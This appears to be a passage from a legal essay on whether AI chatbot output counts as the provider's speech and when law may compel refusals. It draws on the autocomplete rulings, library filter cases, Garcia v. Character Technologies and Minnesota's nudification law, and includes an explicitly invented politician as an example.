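Whether a model's output is the provider's speech or the user's affects who can go to court. If it is the provider's, the provider can defend it but may also be liable when it is false. If it is the user's, the provider may have no free-speech right of its own to defend, and few users would sue over one refused answer. Providers therefore have a reason to stay vague about whose speech it is.

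### When a search engine composes the words

Autocomplete is a close precedent because the search company's own software puts the words together. In May 2010 a German businessman found that Google suggested "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) after his name. He said he had no connection with either. A Cologne appeal court rejected his claim. It reasoned that users would take the suggestions to mean only that other people had searched for those words or that the words appeared on linked pages, which was true.

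Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned that decision in *Google "Autocomplete"* (14 May 2013). The judges reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some factual connection with the name they typed, since Google designs the feature to be helpful. Google's program had made the connection, so the suggestions were Google's "own" content, and Google could not use the exemption for companies that store other people's material.

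But the BGH held that Google could be at fault only for failing to take adequate precautions, because running the software was a lawful business. Google did not generally have to check suggestions in advance, since that would have made the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. Once someone reported a violation, Google had to prevent such violations in future. The judges added that preventive filters might be necessary and feasible for some material, such as child pornography, but could not prevent every violation of personality rights. When the case returned to Cologne, the court found that Google had met its duty over "Betrug" by removing the suggestion quickly, according to IRIS, a European bulletin on media law.

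France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, had considered a different complaint the year before. SNEP, a record producers' association, objected that Google suggested "Torrent", "Megaupload" and "Rapidshare" to people who typed musicians' names. A Paris appeal court refused to order the words removed, partly because the services also carried lawful files and people could still find them without the suggestions. The Cour de cassation (2012) quashed that ruling. It held that removing the words would make the pirated recordings harder to find, and that the measure did not need "total effectiveness". It sent the case to another appeal court rather than ordering the removal itself. Blocman (2012) notes in *Court of Cassation Considers "Google Suggest" Could Facilitate Infringement* that Google had already been filtering piracy terms from its suggestions since early 2011.

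In June 2013, five weeks after the German ruling, the same French court decided that Google had not insulted a company when its suggestions added "escroc" (crook) to the company's name. The Cour de cassation (2013) held that the suggestion did not express any intention of Google's because an automatic process had produced it, although the German judges had found that a similar suggestion conveyed a message.

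The two French rulings are compatible, because a court can order a company to help prevent harm without deciding that the company said anything. A chatbot provider therefore can't avoid a duty to refuse just by showing that its model has no intentions. Whether the company authored the words matters more when someone sues for damages over an insult or a libel.

Under the German approach, a court could easily treat a chatbot's answer as the provider's own content, since the model composes whole paragraphs. The provider would usually have to act only after a complaint, and would have to filter in advance only for material such as child abuse images. The BGH's practical objection to advance checks is weaker now that some providers run classifiers on all their traffic. But users have more at stake. People who lost a Google suggestion could still type the words and get results, whereas a chatbot's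 refusal may leave them with no answer.

### Filters in American libraries

In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech from government restriction. Judges are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops speech before a court has found it unlawful. Judge DuBois, for example, treated Pennsylvania's website blocks as prior restraints. A law that restricts lawful speech because of its content must usually also pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to it, and that no equally workable alternative would restrict less speech.

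A lawsuit over public libraries tested both ideas. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act, libraries that wanted certain federal grants and discounts had to install filters against obscene images and child pornography, and against images harmful to minors when a minor was using the computer. Libraries, their users and website publishers sued. They argued, among other things, that the law was a prior restraint because filtering companies and library staff would suppress material that no court had examined.

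In *American Library Association v. United States* (Becker, 2002), a panel of three federal judges heard 20 witnesses over eight days and struck the law down in May 2002 because it was not narrowly tailored. They found that the four leading filters wrongly blocked lawful pages, and that the thousands identified were only a fraction of the total. The filter companies kept their lists secret, so libraries did not really know what they were blocking. None of the filters' categories matched the legal definitions. The systems that collected pages for review could search only text, even though the law was about images. The judges concluded that nobody at the time could build a filter that avoided both substantial over-blocking and substantial under-blocking.

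They also found less restrictive alternatives. Libraries could penalise people who looked at illegal material, require a parent's consent for children, or place screens where others would not see them. The government pointed out that librarians could unblock a page on request. Becker replied that unblocking could take days, and that many people would be too embarrassed to ask or would want to stay anonymous. One witness had used a library computer to research breast cancer and reconstructive surgery for his mother.

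The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2003, by six votes to three, in *United States v. American Library Association*. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering with a library's choice of which books to buy and did not apply strict scrutiny. He thought any concern about over-blocking was resolved because users could easily have the filter switched off, and that the Constitution did not guarantee them freedom from embarrassment. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that adults would not have to explain their request. Justice Kennedy, writing separately, also relied on users' ability to have the filter switched off, but he left open the possibility of a new challenge if a library could not unblock material promptly.

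The ruling offers limited support for laws that compel refusals. A library could avoid Congress's condition by declining the subsidy, whereas a chatbot provider faces penalties. A chatbot user also usually has no one to ask to turn the filter off, and applying to a verification programme like Anthropic's is much more demanding than asking a librarian. An off switch would make no sense for child abuse images, which adults have no right to obtain, but it would make more sense for medical or historical questions that a filter had misclassified.

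Filters have improved so much since 2002 that a court would need new evidence on how many lawful requests a particular law stops.

### Is a model's answer speech?

The First Amendment would offer little protection against a duty to refuse if a model's answers were not speech. A federal judge in Florida raised that possibility in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The case did not involve a law requiring refusals.

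On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage". She wrote that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She let the claims about the product go ahead only where they concerned the app's design, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed.

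In a scathing 2025 post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman answered that stringing words together is what speech means, and that the only sensible question for the judge was who the speaker was. He suspected that the defendants had emphasised listeners' rights because claiming to be the publisher could hurt them in a defamation case. He also rejected the distinction between an app's design and its content.

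Goldman is persuasive on the first point. If people have a right to receive information, it would be odd for them to lose that right because software wrote the text. But he goes too far on the second. A court can order a company to check its users' ages without considering what the chatbot says, although an age check may raise free-speech problems of its own. A compelled refusal always depends on what the user asked for or what the answer contains, so treating the chatbot as a product helps to justify the age check much more than the refusal.

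The case settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could review the ruling, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts the ruling with a state decision in Georgia, which suggested that a chatbot's output could be expressive speech. A June 2025 essay in Verfassungsblog argued that the First Amendment may cover some AI output but not necessarily all of it.

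The question remains open in other cases. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements that its AI made (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). In October a widow argued that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defence to her claim that ChatGPT had helped the man who killed her husband in a shooting at Florida State University (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

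If AI output counted as speech, the law could still restrict some of it. American law allows people to sue over false and damaging statements, and it leaves some categories of speech, such as obscenity, unprotected. But a state would have to justify its choice of forbidden answers. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom, in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), prefers that result to letting the government determine what AI may say. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a more specific warning that, without that protection, a government could bar chatbots from recognising more than two genders.

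### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law, signed on 7 May 2026, directly tests these arguments. It bans technology that creates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original picture did not show them. MPR News (2026) reports that companies could face a penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use. The law exempts services that require technical skill from the user, so it mainly affects tools that do the work automatically.

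xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad restriction on speech that could cover pictures of shirtless men and harmless images of people in swimwear, according to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. It also objected that a platform could be liable after taking good-faith, state-of-the-art precautions. The European and British rules on similar tools make some allowance for a provider's precautions.

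In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office first argued that a company whose tool helps others to speak has no First Amendment interest of its own. In Amsterdam, xAI had itself described Grok as its users' tool. The state also argued that xAI could not sue on its users' behalf, since xAI already forbids them to make such pictures. In *Garcia*, by contrast, the judge had let the defendant company rely on its users' rights.

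The state argued next that the law regulates conduct, because it concerns a feature of a tool. This argument is hard to accept in full, because whether the feature is illegal depends on what its pictures show. The state made a stronger point in noting that xAI had challenged the whole law before anyone enforced it. To win such a challenge, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. xAI had described harmless uses of Grok, such as colouring pages of dinosaurs, but had given no evidence of how common they were compared with dangerous ones.

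The state also said that the law implicitly exempts parody, because it covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. That would protect a crude cartoon, but it may not protect a lifelike picture of a president as the emperor with no clothes, even if the caption makes the joke obvious.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He based the second ruling on findings that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply" and that xAI would have sued sooner if it had truly feared irreparable damage, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Days later he refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that a federal appeals court put the law on hold.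 The pause is temporary and does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). It had an interest in saying so, but the size of the penalty makes the threat credible. If a lawful edit is worth 10 cents to the company and the state fines every violation, the penalty threshold is about one in five million. xAI would do better to refuse any edit with a higher chance of being unlawful. The state answered that the company could simply adjust its tool. That might be cheap for xAI, but the users who lost lawful edits would bear much of the cost.

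### The case for a duty to refuse

Some outputs are unlawful whoever makes them. Nobody has a right to a sexual image made from a photograph of a real child, so refusing to produce one does not deny the user anything the law allows. Accusing someone of a crime that never happened harms that person whether a journalist writes the accusation or a model generates it.

The exact scope of a ban can still affect whether it is constitutional. Minnesota's lawyers wrote that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no First Amendment protection. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), however, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children, because the ban included images that were neither obscene nor pictures of real victims. Minnesota's law avoids much of that problem by covering only images of identifiable people.

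A chatbot provider also has more control than a platform that hosts finished posts from strangers, because the provider can check each answer before the user receives it. The provider can therefore prevent a harmful image from ever existing, whereas a platform often removes one only after others have copied it.

Refusing a request may also restrict less speech than deleting a post. When Epix blocked Laura Blain's websites, people lost access to pages she had already written. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can usually still write the article or draw the cartoon. This argument works poorly for questions, because people can't supply an answer they don't know.

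### The case against

Legislators often define forbidden content in words that engineers cannot apply with confidence, as in India's ban on false depictions of people or events. To be safe, providers that have to guess will refuse many lawful requests. American courts can strike down vague laws partly for this reason.

The user also gets no hearing before a refusal. In an ordinary libel case, a judge hears from the person who made the statement before deciding whether it was unlawful. When a court order requires a model to refuse, a classifier or the model decides within seconds, and the user was not in court when the judge made the order. Holding a hearing for each of several million requests a day would be impossible, but users could at least be allowed to challenge a refusal afterwards, as the CJEU required in *UPC Telekabel* for internet users blocked from a website.

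People can challenge only the refusals they know about. Blain noticed that her websites were missing and so discovered that her provider had blocked them. When a model refuses, no page goes missing, and the model may give a vague reply that the user does not recognise as a refusal. Even a user who notices the refusal may not know whether the law required it or the company chose it. A government could therefore suppress criticism through refusals that appeared to be the provider's own policy.

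These objections are strongest against broad duties to refuse requests for political, medical or historical information. They are weaker against a ban on one well-defined kind of image, because fewer lawful requests resemble the banned ones and a wrongly refused user usually loses less.

### Weighing one refusal in Europe

European judges usually weigh the competing rights and ask whether the restriction is proportionate. The BGH weighed R.S.'s right to protect his reputation against Google's freedom of opinion and freedom to do business, and considered how useful suggestions were to searchers. R.S.'s right outweighed Google's because the judges had to assume at that stage that the suggestions were false, and nobody has to accept untrue statements of fact about themselves.

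The same method gives different results for different refusals about Councillor Anna Berg, the invented politician whom a court has cleared of taking a bribe from Holt. If the chatbot refuses to assert that she took the bribe, she gains a great deal and its users lose almost nothing. If it refuses to say that a court found the accusation false, it harms both her and the user. If it declines every question about her, a court would have to ask whether a narrower measure was available, a question the Turkish judges failed to ask in *Yıldırım*. If a court applied the limits in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* and *Poland* to a chatbot, they would also count against such a broad filter.

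Google similarly argued in the French "escroc" case that people cannot forbid every search aid about themselves just because it might lead to unpleasant remarks. The court ruled on other grounds, but the principle fits Berg's case well. She can object to a false accusation without gaining control over everything a chatbot says about her.
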